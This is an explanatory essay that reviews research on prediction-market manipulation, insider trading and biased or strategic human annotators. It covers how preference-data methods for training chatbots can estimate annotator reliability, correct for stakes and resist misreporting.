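Accurate prices are of little use to people who have stopped trusting them. For *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan ran 196 markets, each with eight traders and four managers. One of three states of the world was true, and the traders' combined clues revealed which. The managers saw the prices and voted on a policy. The right policy earned them 400 units, a wrong one cost them 400, and a safe option paid 100.

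In some markets, two of the eight traders stood to gain 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether these manipulators were present. In the others, people knew only that there was a 50% chance they were.

| Market | Highest price matched the true state | Votes that followed the highest price |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew it | 92.9% | 89.3% |
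| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95.2% | 75.6% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew it | 75% | 58.9% |
| Manipulators, but people only suspected them | 68% | 58.0% |

Suspicion alone did not stop prices from indicating the truth, but it made managers ignore them. Managers would have earned 374 units on average if they had always followed the highest price, but their actual votes earned 237, or 37% less.

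The managers overreacted when manipulators were actually present. They could have had 100 units by ignoring the market and taking the safe option. Following the price would still have paid more than that, but their votes were worth less. Many had voted against the price, as though manipulation made it indicate the wrong choice.

These managers had a warning but no estimate of the damage, much like someone who reads a labeled report with no offset. Choo and colleagues suggest restricting who may take part, partly because decision-makers would then trust the result more. This is a good argument for exclusion, since a slightly better price doesn't help if people disregard it because manipulators are present.

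Knowing about the manipulators seemed to help the other traders a little, but they corrected for only a small part of the manipulation.

#### A test on live markets

Laboratory markets last a few minutes, and their participants have just heard about manipulators in the instructions. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested 817 real markets on Manifold, a website where users bet on questions about politics, technology and other topics. Users bet with a currency they could donate to charity but not cash in. The researchers randomly assigned each market to receive a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. The bets contained no information about the questions.

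Other traders did not completely undo the bets. The gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank from 10 points to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The researchers had skipped any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

Traders closed 33% of the gap in a week in markets with more traders than the typical market, compared with 17% in other markets. They closed 47% when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and 23% when it did not. The Metaculus comparison rests on few markets and could be due to chance, but it is plausible because a forecast from another site gives traders something to check the price against, much as a reference set can be used to check a biased annotator's labels.

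Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They pushed these prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Part of the effect again disappeared within days and part stayed, so play money alone does not explain the weak correction on Manifold.

The difference from Hanson and Oprea's model is mostly in what traders expect. Traders in the model know about the manipulator and subtract the average push, whereas those on Manifold had no particular reason to suspect a 5-point move, and some probably took it as a sign that another user knew something. How traders interpret the price also matters in Rasooly and Rozzi's own model, where a push lasts forever if traders adopt the market price as their belief. Even when traders ignored the price and relied on their own opinions, a simulated market of 11 people reversed only about 40% of the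 push, because risk-averse traders limit how much they bet against a price they think is wrong.

### Should regulators ban insiders or make them report?

The United States has regulated insider trading since 1934. Defenders of the ban say insiders cheat other investors and drive them away, while critics reply that insiders' trades bring useful information into prices. *Insider Trading* (Leland, 1992) uses a model to test these arguments and concludes that many on both sides are correct.

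In his model, a company sells shares to pay for investment, and sells more of them when the price is high. If insiders are allowed to trade, prices reflect more information and are higher on average, and investment tends to rise. Insiders and the company's original owners gain. Outside investors lose, as do people who have to trade for reasons such as needing cash. Whether the total effect is positive depends on how strongly investment responds to the share price. The gains can exceed the losses if a more informative price leads to better investment decisions, but a ban on insider trading tends to be better if the company would invest the same amount anyway, because the extra information is then of little use.

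The value of a developer's own test results likewise depends on whether they will change anyone's decision, such as whether to delay a release. Leland also assumes that inside information never reaches the price under a ban on insider trading. This makes the ban look worse than it might be in practice, since a company can publish what its managers know without letting them trade on it.

#### Insiders can drive out other researchers

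Fishman and Hagerty (1992) showed in *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices* that a price can become less accurate when insiders join the market, even though traders then know more in total. This challenged the main argument for letting insiders trade.

In the model, professional analysts pay for research and recover the cost by trading. An insider gets better information for free. Competition from the insider cuts the analysts' profits, and some of them stop doing research.

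Suppose the public's initial knowledge of a company counts as one unit of information, measured as precision (the inverse of variance). Each analyst's research also counts as one unit, and the insider's knowledge counts as four. As in Kyle's model, traders hold back to avoid moving the price against themselves, so the price reflects only part of what they know. By Fishman and Hagerty's formula, a trader with *k* units adds *k*/(2 + *k*) units to the price. An analyst therefore adds a third of a unit, and the insider, who knows four times as much, adds two-thirds, which is only twice as much.

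If ten analysts can just cover their costs without an insider, only seven can once the insider arrives. The total information that traders hold rises from 10 units to 11, but the price's accuracy falls from 4.33 units to 4, because the insider adds two-thirds of a unit and the loss of three analysts removes a whole unit. The loss of accuracy is small in this example, but it grows as the insider's information improves, as long as some analysts remain.

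Insider trading can also make a price more accurate, as when a better-informed insider replaces the only analyst who would have studied the company. Fishman and Hagerty infer that insider trading is more likely to make prices less accurate for large companies, which many analysts follow, and more accurate for small ones. Insiders also reduce accuracy less when analysts' costs differ widely, because fewer analysts are close to giving up.

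AI evaluation could have a similar problem. If a developer publishes a large test of its own model, an outside group may decide that a smaller one isn't worth the money. The developer's results would then be most useful for models that nobody else was going to test, and most likely to displace outside work on well-known models. This is only an analogy, since most outside evaluators don't depend on trading profits, but it suggests a drawback of including interested parties that labeling does not remove. If outsiders stop testing, there is also less data for a reference set.

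Fishman and Hagerty add that a company's shareholders may choose to allow insider trading even when society would be better off without it, because accurate prices also benefit people who own no shares. This is a reason not to let companies decide for themselves whether to allow insider trading.

#### Disclosure and disguise

A regulator can also let insiders trade and make them report their trades afterwards. An insider who reports later still profits from the first trade, whereas the insider in the Glosten-Milgrom example had to reveal themselves first and so had no reason to trade. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) studies this rule in a version of Kyle's model with several rounds of trading.

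In the earlier example with 100 shares of noise, Kyle's insider buys ten shares for every unit by which the asset is underpriced. If the insider had to report a purchase of 100 shares, everyone could work out that the price was 10 too low, and the insider could earn nothing more in the next round. The insider therefore has a reason to make the order harder to interpret, even by selling an asset they know is underpriced. Huddart and colleagues call this dissimulation and distinguish it from manipulation.

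Disclosure works even though the insider partly disguises what the trades reveal. Compared with Kyle's market, where insiders never report their trades, prices approach the true value faster and the insider earns less. The insider can blur the signal only by giving up some profit, and so doesn't hide everything.

This means labels can be useful even when the labeled party knows about them and adapts. They remain useful because disguise is expensive for an insider, who pays for a misleading trade with their own money.

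### Where the analogy breaks down

Annotators rarely lose money when they are wrong, even if they vote for their employer's worse answer, and a more honest rater earns nothing by voting the other way. Hanson and Oprea's mechanism therefore doesn't work here, because it needs the biased side's losses to fund research by the other side. Of the experiments, the one by Deck and colleagues is closest to this situation, because its manipulators did not bear their trading losses. In that experiment, the price lost all its information.

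A developer could pay annotators for accuracy, but would need a correct answer to measure it by. Prediction markets get one when the election takes place or the company reports its sales. Choo and colleagues note that there is no straightforward way to decide what the asset should pay when a question has no clear resolution or the quantity is hard to observe. No later event will show whether one chatbot answer was more helpful than another. Judgments of computer code and forecasts of what a model will be able to do by a given date are closer to bets, because someone can check them by running the program or testing the model.

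Markets also let people who know more trade more, so someone who is sure that a price is wrong can bet heavily against it and may outweigh many careless traders. In ordinary preference data, each annotator judges the items they receive and each vote counts once, so a well-informed annotator who notices a campaign to favor company A cannot cast extra votes to cancel it.

Dealers also learn from their losses. In the Glosten-Milgrom example, a dealer who believed that only 10% of traders were insiders would set the ask at 55 and lose an average of 10 per sale. After a few hundred sales, the mistake would be obvious. A developer who underestimates the number of interested annotators gets no such warning, because the reward model trains normally on whatever votes it is given.

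## How can a reward model use the knowledge of who gave each preference?

If preference records identify the annotator, the developer can estimate how often each annotator is wrong and how strongly each favors a side they have a stake in. Most work on preference data has focused on error rates, using methods that began in medical statistics. These methods handle careless annotators well but can overlook one with a stake in the outcome, or even give that person extra weight.

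### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody has the true answers to check them against. Their method keeps a table of error rates for each observer, in which each row gives the probability of each report for one possible true answer.

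For preference data, the two rows can be "first answer better" and "second answer better". An annotator who picks the first answer 95% of the time when it is better and 30% of the time when it is worse has the rows (95%, 5%) and (30%, 70%). The table therefore shows the annotator's lean toward the first answer as well as their overall error rate.

The method finds the tables and the true answers together:

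1. Guess which answer is better in each pair, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and fill in each annotator's table by counting.
3. Use the tables to recompute the probability that each answer is better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability of a truth *t* is proportional to how common that truth is, π, times the table entry *C* for each vote:

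$$\Pr(t \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_t \prod_k C^{(k)}_{t,\,\text{vote}_k}$$

For example, three annotators might be right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The first votes for answer A and the other two vote for B. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the probability that A is better is now 80%, because the one good annotator outweighs the two poor ones. In the next round, step 2 counts the first annotator's vote as 0.8 of a correct vote and the other two votes as 0.2 each.

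This procedure is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure". No round makes the observed votes less probable under the model, though the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The multiplication in step 3 assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, an assumption that is often false for people who share a stake.

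### Reliability in preference training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the table to one number per annotator, the probability that a label from that person is correct. It also uses the current preferences of the chatbot being trained as evidence, so the method works even if only one person judged each pair.

Say the chatbot gives the recorded winner a 20% chance of being the better answer. If the label came from an annotator who is right 90% of the time, the probability that it is correct is

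$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.69$$

If the annotator is right only 60% of the time, the probability is 0.27. Training favors the recorded winner in the first case and the recorded loser in the second. An annotator's reliability is the average of these probabilities over all their labels.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if the chatbot starts with bad preferences, because it could then confirm wrong labels. By the same logic, a chatbot that already favored one company's style would mark down the annotators who voted against that company.

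In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) keep the full Dawid-Skene tables and add ties as a third answer. They use the tables to pick a winner for each pair, drop tied pairs, and give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. If the annotators are equally reliable and the weighting formula uses its standard setting, a pair with a 3–2 vote gets about 58% as much weight as a pair with a 5–0 vote.

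Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate scores and reliabilities jointly by putting a reliability β into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\Pr(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(\beta_k (r_i - r_j)\big)$$

A worker with β = 1 follows the scores, one with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 tends to choose the worse item. The probability of each choice depends only on the product of β and the score difference, so doubling every score and halving every β leaves it unchanged. The scale therefore has to be fixed by convention.

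| Method | Data | Measure | Plain training | With reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 227 people comparing chatbot answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | The same dataset, MultiPref | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Shejole and colleagues | 4,091 people judging which of two faces is older | Pairs ranked correctly | 79.01% | 79.21% |
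| Shejole and colleagues | 624 people judging which of two passages is harder to read | Pairs ranked correctly | 68.04% | 69.59% |

AlpacaEval 2 is a test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rates in the table are adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. Both chatbot experiments in the table trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the recorded choices without a separate reward model.

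The gain on faces was probably tiny because the dataset's compilers had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of workers, the methods that estimate workers' reliability degraded much less than plain Bradley-Terry. On the reading passages, the older CrowdBT scored 70.02%, slightly better than their own method.

It is less clear how much of the chatbot gains came from knowing who the annotators were. Cao and colleagues got their largest improvements, up to 7 percentage points, on data without annotator names, where they treated all labels as coming from one person. On MultiPref, they compared their method with plain DPO, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the names.

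Huang and colleagues also saw gains on HelpSteer2, which has no annotator names either, so they used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. Their method discards contested pairs, among other things, as shown by the rise in the share of ties from about 12% to 29% on MultiPref and to 32% on HelpSteer2. Discarding the pairs that annotators felt least sure about gave a win rate of 36.1%, against 38.3% for the full method, so the reliability estimates contributed something. But with a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method lowered DPO's score on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult questions, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

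### A consistent partisan looks reliable

These reliability estimates don't account for which company wrote each answer. Suppose an employee judges 100 pairs of answers. In 80 pairs, both answers come from other companies, and the employee picks the better one 90% of the time. The other 20 pairs compare the employer's answer with a rival's, and the employee always votes for the employer's, which is better in half of them. The employee is then right on 82 of the 100 pairs, compared with 75 for a neutral but careless annotator. Weighting by reliability would give the employee more influence than the neutral annotator even on the 20 pairs where the employee's vote contains no information about which answer is better.

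In the formula of Shejole and colleagues, two equally good answers each have a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever the reliability β is. No value of β can therefore describe an employee who picks the employer's answer in 73% of such pairs.

Whether a Dawid-Skene table shows an employee's favoritism depends on how the analyst defines its rows. If the rows are "first answer better" and "second answer better", and the employer's answer is equally often in either place, the favoritism looks like ordinary mistakes in both directions. If the rows are "employer's answer better" and "rival's answer better", the second row would show the employee voting for the employer's answer every time, even though the rival's was better.

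An interested majority causes a worse failure. If three such employees and two outsiders who are right 90% of the time judge the employer-rival pairs, the majority vote in step 1 goes to the employer in every pair, because the employees always agree. Step 2 then estimates that the employees are never wrong and that the outsiders are right only half the time, which is no better than chance. Step 3 therefore gives the outsiders no weight, and further rounds change nothing. The method fails because it assumes that people make mistakes independently, which would make three people who always agree almost certainly right.

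Shejole and colleagues' model has a similar ambiguity. Multiplying every score and every β by −1 doesn't change the predicted votes, so the votes alone can't distinguish honest workers from workers who all prefer the worse item. Resolving the ambiguity requires outside information, such as known answers for some pairs or good reason to think most workers are honest.

#### Removing inconsistent annotators

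A developer might drop annotators who contradict themselves to remove noise, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* that this can also shift the result in one direction.

Raters often contradict themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, one person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting on three occasions and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, one gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

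For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues measured each annotator's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a topic with how much they varied across random prompts. Annotators with above-median consistency rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than less consistent annotators did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority rated a prompt harmful or harmless for 18.6% of prompts.

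The paper's appendix simulates panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed label when the panel came from the consistent half, and 11 when it came from the inconsistent half. If the 18.6% figure combines both comparisons, removing inconsistent annotators changes fewer than 18.6% of labels.

Either way, the flips don't show which labels are right. The measure favors people who rate every prompt on a topic alike over people who distinguish mild prompts from severe ones. A campaigner who gave every prompt about weapons the maximum score would look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks cannot detect people who consistently apply a different criterion, and they leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

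### Adding an offset to the formula

Reliability multiplies the difference between two scores, but a stake adds something to one side. The correction therefore needs a term of its own:

$$\Pr(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + \theta_k (s_{ki} - s_{kj})\big)$$

Here *s*<sub>ki</sub> is 1 if annotator *k* has a stake in answer *i* and 0 otherwise, and θ<sub>k</sub> is the annotator's offset. The extra term is zero when the annotator has no stake in either answer or the same stake in both.

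For example, a firm's staff prefer its answers to rivals' in 70% of pairs, and independent annotators who judge the same pairs prefer them in 55%. Bradley-Terry scores are on the log-odds scale, which takes the logarithm of the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other:

$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 0.85 \qquad \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 0.20$$

The staff's offset is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. Its standard error is about 0.09 with 1,000 votes from each group, but about 0.21 with 1,000 staff votes and only 100 independent ones. The size of the reference set therefore limits the precision of the estimate.

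During training, the developer adds 0.65 to the score of the firm's answer whenever a staff member compares it with a rival's. If the firm's true lead is 0.20, the model predicts that staff will choose the firm 70% of the time. Each vote for the firm raises its lead in proportion to 0.30, the probability of the opposite vote, and each vote against it lowers the lead in proportion to 0.70. If 100 staff votes split 70 to 30 as predicted, the increases and decreases cancel (70 × 0.30 = 30 × 0.70), and the lead stays at 0.20.

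Without the offset, training on the same votes would raise the lead to 0.85. A reward model that scores answers from their text would then give higher scores for whatever sets the firm's answers apart, such as their length or tone, and a chatbot trained on those scores would learn to imitate it. After training the reward model, the developer leaves out the offset so that new answers get scores without the staff's favoritism. An LLM judge that compares its own answers with others' can have an offset too.

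Shejole and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind, which gives each worker a separate offset. It ranked 79.08% of face pairs and 68.19% of passage pairs correctly, hardly more than plain Bradley-Terry. These workers had no obvious stake in any face or passage, so there may have been little favoritism to remove. The method also did badly when there were many spammers. An offset corrects for favoritism and β corrects for carelessness, so a developer who expects both problems would need both terms.

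An offset measures how far staff disagree with the reference group, but that disagreement is not always bias. If the staff are engineers who notice bugs that outsiders miss, some of the 0.65 reflects knowledge, which the correction removes. The developer can help distinguish knowledge from bias by checking staff votes on pairs of rivals' answers, where staff have less reason to take sides. If staff are much more accurate than outsiders on those pairs, the developer should find better-qualified outsiders before trusting the offset. The correction also assumes that staff don't exaggerate their votes once they know about it.

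### What staff votes can show without a reference set

When nobody independent has judged the firm's answers against its rivals', the developer has to leave the offset free, so any value is possible. A 70% preference among staff could come from a lead of 0.20 and an offset of 0.65, a lead of 0.85 and no favoritism, or a deficit of 0.15 and an offset of 1.00. Adding any number to all the firm's scores and subtracting it from the offset leaves every predicted staff vote unchanged, so no number of staff votes can determine the offset.

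| Pair that staff judge | What their votes measure |
|---|---|
| Two of the firm's answers | The difference in quality |
| Two rivals' answers | The difference in quality |
| The firm's answer and a rival's | The firm's lead plus the offset |

Leaving the offset free has the same effect as excluding the staff on the estimate of the firm's average lead over its rivals, but it keeps information that exclusion would lose about other questions. For example, the reward model can still learn from staff preferences between two drafts by the firm's own model, because the offset applies to both drafts and cancels out.

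Staff votes also show where the firm is relatively strong. Suppose staff choose the firm's answers in 79% of pairs about coding and 59% of pairs about writing. On the log-odds scale, these are 1.32 and 0.36, so the firm's lead is 0.96 larger in coding than in writing, whatever the offset is. If independent annotators put its average lead at 0.20, it leads by 0.68 in coding and trails by 0.28 in writing. Unbiased judges would choose its answers about 66% of the time in coding and 43% in writing.

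This works only if staff favor the firm equally on both kinds of prompt. If they recognize its code more easily than its prose, their offset may be larger for code, and the gap of 0.96 would partly reflect that difference.

When the assumption holds, the staff votes make the estimate of the gap between coding and writing more precise. With 100 independent votes on each kind of prompt, the standard error of the gap is about 0.29. Adding 500 staff votes on each kind, with a free offset, reduces it to 0.13. The standard error of the average lead stays at about 0.15 with or without the staff votes.

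A developer may also have an estimate of the staff offset from earlier comparisons. If past offsets averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 1,000 new staff votes provide as much information about the firm's lead as about 90 independent votes. As with the developer's failure rate, a larger sample adds little, and even an unlimited number of staff votes would be equivalent to only about 100 independent ones.

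### Does a group label add anything to an ID?

An employer's name labels a group whose members may differ widely. Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each person in it.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 labels from 5,002 people to test whether demographic groups help predict how individuals label online comments as toxic. Their baseline model learned a separate output layer for each annotator. A second model added a layer shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation, and a third used random groups of the same sizes instead. The model with real groups did not perform significantly better than the baseline or the model with random groups.

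In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) revisited the question with a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and five datasets covering topics such as politeness, offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Before each text, they gave the model the annotator's ID number, the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), or both.

Demographic traits helped the model somewhat in predicting how known annotators would rate new texts, and annotator IDs helped much more. Adding the traits to the IDs made no substantial difference. Neither kind of label helped much with annotators the model had never seen. The traits had mainly improved predictions for people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so they had worked as a substitute for an ID.

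Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting result from Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who found that demographic traits improved predictions, while annotator IDs made them worse than predictions from the text alone.

A group label is more promising for a stake than for a demographic trait. Age or gender might affect any rating in any direction, but an employer's name indicates which answers the person is likely to favor. Orlikowski and colleagues note that group differences seem strongest when the content concerns the group, as when LGBTQ annotators rate homophobic comments. Employees who judge their own company's answers are in a comparable position. This is only an inference, because neither experiment recorded anyone's employer or financial interests.

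With enough votes from each annotator, a developer can use annotator IDs to detect a stake that nobody declared. If an annotator picks one firm's answers in 70 of 100 pairs and others pick them 55% of the time, the annotator's apparent offset is 0.65 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.22. Only about two neutral annotators in 1,000 would favor the firm that strongly by chance. A large pool will still include some of them, so the developer should treat such a record only as a reason to ask about the person's interests.

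The group label matters most for people with few votes. A new employee has no record, so the best available guess of their offset is their colleagues' average. If individual offsets vary around 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.5, that average is as informative about the new employee as about 19 of their own votes on pairs with a known lead. After 100 such votes, the employee's own record should get about 84% of the weight.

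## What if annotators adjust their answers to the rule that uses them?

Suppose three annotators each report how formal a chatbot should sound, on a scale with no limits. Their ideal values are 2, 3 and 10. If they report honestly and the developer takes the average, the chatbot ends up at 5. The annotator who wants 10 can get it by reporting 25, because (2 + 3 + 25)/3 is 10. The others can respond with large negative numbers, and soon the developer can learn little from the reports about what anyone wants.

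If the developer takes the median instead, the result is 3 when everyone reports honestly. The annotator who wants 10 can't raise the median by reporting 25 or 1,000, and reporting less than 3 would move it further from 10. The annotator who wants 2 can't lower the median, and reporting more than 3 would raise it. The third annotator wants 3 and already gets it. Nobody gains by misreporting, so the median is strategyproof here.

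The median achieves this by ignoring how far away the extreme reports are. If only the annotator who wants 10 knows the subject, that knowledge is lost.

### How to exaggerate with a vote

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for models trained on comparisons. Each of *k* labelers judges *n* pairs of answers and values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as detail and friendliness. A strategic labeler votes as someone with different weights would. The developer wants the policy (the trained model's rule for choosing answers) that labelers value most on average. A training method is strategyproof if, whatever the other labelers do, no labeler can expect to get a policy they value more by voting strategically.

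Labelers can exaggerate even when they vote between answers instead of scoring them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who likes an answer one point more than another picks it 73% of the time. If they pick it every time, their preference looks much stronger than it is.

Labelers can also invent a dislike. Suppose one labeler cares only about detail and another only about friendliness:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
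|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Friendliness | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total value to both labelers | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total if the detail-lover pretends to dislike friendliness | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When the labelers vote honestly, the policy chooses A. The labeler who prefers detail can make it choose B by voting dishonestly, which raises that labeler's value from 0.50 to 0.75 and leaves the other with none. In a similar example, the same tactic defeats MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect the worst-off labeler, because the labeler who prefers detail appears to get no value from A.

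A single strategic labeler can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten labelers each give usefulness a weight of 1, and the method allows weights up to 10. Answer A scores 0.99 on usefulness, so it is worth 9.9 to them in total. Answer B is useless, but it scores 0.1 on a feature that only an eleventh labeler values, also with a weight of 1, and 0.995 on layout, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler pretends to give layout a weight of 10, B appears to be worth 9.95 and wins. The total value falls from 9.9 to 0.1, and only the eleventh labeler gains. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic labeler can destroy almost all the value of the policy this way, however many votes the developer collects.

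Their examples concern methods that estimate each labeler's preferences separately. Ordinary training pools the votes, which can encourage a different kind of misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes pooled training as an implicit Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. A labeler who wants answer A to win and sees B as its main rival therefore has a reason to vote for a bad answer C over B.

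Pooling is not always open to manipulation, however. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pooled model can have the same average effect as drawing a random labeler for each question and following that person's choice. If labelers already vote for their preferred answer every time, they have no way to exaggerate, and pooling is strategyproof. This result assumes the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that it chooses between answers with the probabilities it learned from the votes. A chatbot trained to give whichever answer scores highest violates the second assumption, so the Borda problem can return.

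### The price of a strategyproof rule

In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if a voting rule is strategyproof and can select any of three or more options, one fixed voter must decide every outcome. Adding chance helps little, because a strategyproof rule can then only pick at random among rules that let one voter decide and rules that choose between two fixed options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues rewrite voting problems as training problems, so the theorem also applies to training methods. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite answer, worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the others. They share a second choice worth 0.99 to each, for a total of 9.9, but a method that follows one labeler achieves a total of only about 1. With *k* labelers, any strategyproof method can do about *k* times worse than the best policy, even with unlimited data.

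This is a worst-case result over all possible preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider models that choose between two answers at a time. For these models, a majority vote on each pair is strategyproof, and no single person has to decide everything. They also tested the random-labeler rule on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In theory, the rule can lose almost all the achievable value if a few people care strongly about something that most people weakly oppose. The loss was limited in these four datasets because people's preferences did not follow that pattern.

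### The pessimistic median

To avoid the *k*-fold loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and then apply the median to each feature. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each labeler, estimate the weights that best explain their votes, along with a range of other plausible weights.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across labelers, for every combination of plausible weights.
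3. Score each policy by its value under the least favorable of these medians.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The third step makes the algorithm "pessimistic". It guards against policies that look good only because the developer has little data about them.

If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. Because it must estimate them from votes, an error can change whether the median weight on a feature is positive or negative, which leaves a small incentive to misreport. With *d* features, the most a labeler can gain shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), so four times as many comparisons per person halve it. The shortfall from the best policy is at most about

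$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out constants and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. More labelers help only if each of them judges many more pairs. If *k* doubles, *n* has to quadruple to stop the part with *n* from growing.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The value of an answer must be a weighted sum of known features, and the policy must be able to set each feature independently. The method can then treat each feature as a separate one-dimensional vote, like the vote on formality. But real features often conflict, as when more detail makes an answer longer. Each labeler's pairs must also cover the whole range of possible policies, because a misreport could push the model far from the best one.

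The bound on the shortfall also requires the median and the average to be close when there are many labelers, which is true if preferences are spread symmetrically but not if they are lopsided. If 30% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 70% give it −0.1, the average is 0.23 and the median is −0.1. The policy will avoid the feature even though people value it on average, and recruiting more labelers won't change that.

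The algorithm estimates weights for each labeler separately, so it needs a record of which votes came from the same person, but not of anyone's employer or other stakes. This is useful when people hide their interests, but it also means that the method limits the influence of a stake without correcting for it. Suppose 40 of 100 labelers work for company A and want the model to copy its style as closely as possible. The median then falls at about the 50th of the 60 outsiders, counting up from the one who likes the style least. Without the employees, it would fall at about the 30th. Exaggerating gains the employees nothing, but their presence still moves the median, and they would control it if they controlled most of the accounts.

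A strategyproof rule also leaves annotators' biases in place. It gives them a reason to vote for what they want, and an employee may want the employer to win. On questions of fact, the developer still needs to offset that bias or use a disinterested judge.

### Giving more weight to people who were right

If the truth comes out later, a developer can reward accuracy with influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have labelers report the probability that one answer is better. After each round the developer learns from customers which answer they preferred, and multiplies each labeler's weight by

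$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{report} - \text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α sets how harsh the penalty is. With several questions in a round, the rule uses the average squared error.

Suppose a labeler believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being better. The expected squared error is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1. If α is 0.5 and the labeler faces one such question per round, reporting honestly leaves them with about 2.8 times as much weight after 20 rounds as claiming certainty would. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is best under this rule, and that the system's average error approaches that of the best labeler. They tested the rule on simulated labelers.

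Hao and Duan's paper also concludes that the median is not truthful, but this is because its labelers have a different goal from the annotators in the formality example. Those annotators wanted a result close to their ideal, while Hao and Duan's labelers each want the developer to use their own report, so under a median they all try to guess the middle.

Labelers in this model want as much total weight as possible. An employee might instead build up weight by judging rivals' answers honestly, then use it to favor their employer. The developer can block this by keeping a separate accuracy record for comparisons that involve the employer, but it needs to know who the employer is.

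### Paying for careful work

Developers can also pay annotators for quality, if they can measure it. The usual method is to have experts check a sample of each annotator's work, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that this is expensive. Many pairs are close calls, so disagreement with an expert is weak evidence of carelessness. On three of four preference datasets, telling careful annotators from careless ones took roughly 100 to 500 checked items per person, even under optimistic assumptions. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, experts would have to check roughly 10% to 50% of a week's work.

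Another method is to show annotators some pairs twice and see whether their answers match. This avoids comparing annotators with different tastes, and in the paper's analysis it often needs fewer checks. But like the consistency filters described earlier, it can't detect an annotator who consistently favors one side.

Another method is to hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends questions that have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. In an experiment with 90 annotators, passing these questions predicted accuracy on the other items better than following an obvious instruction such as "Please select the first option" did.

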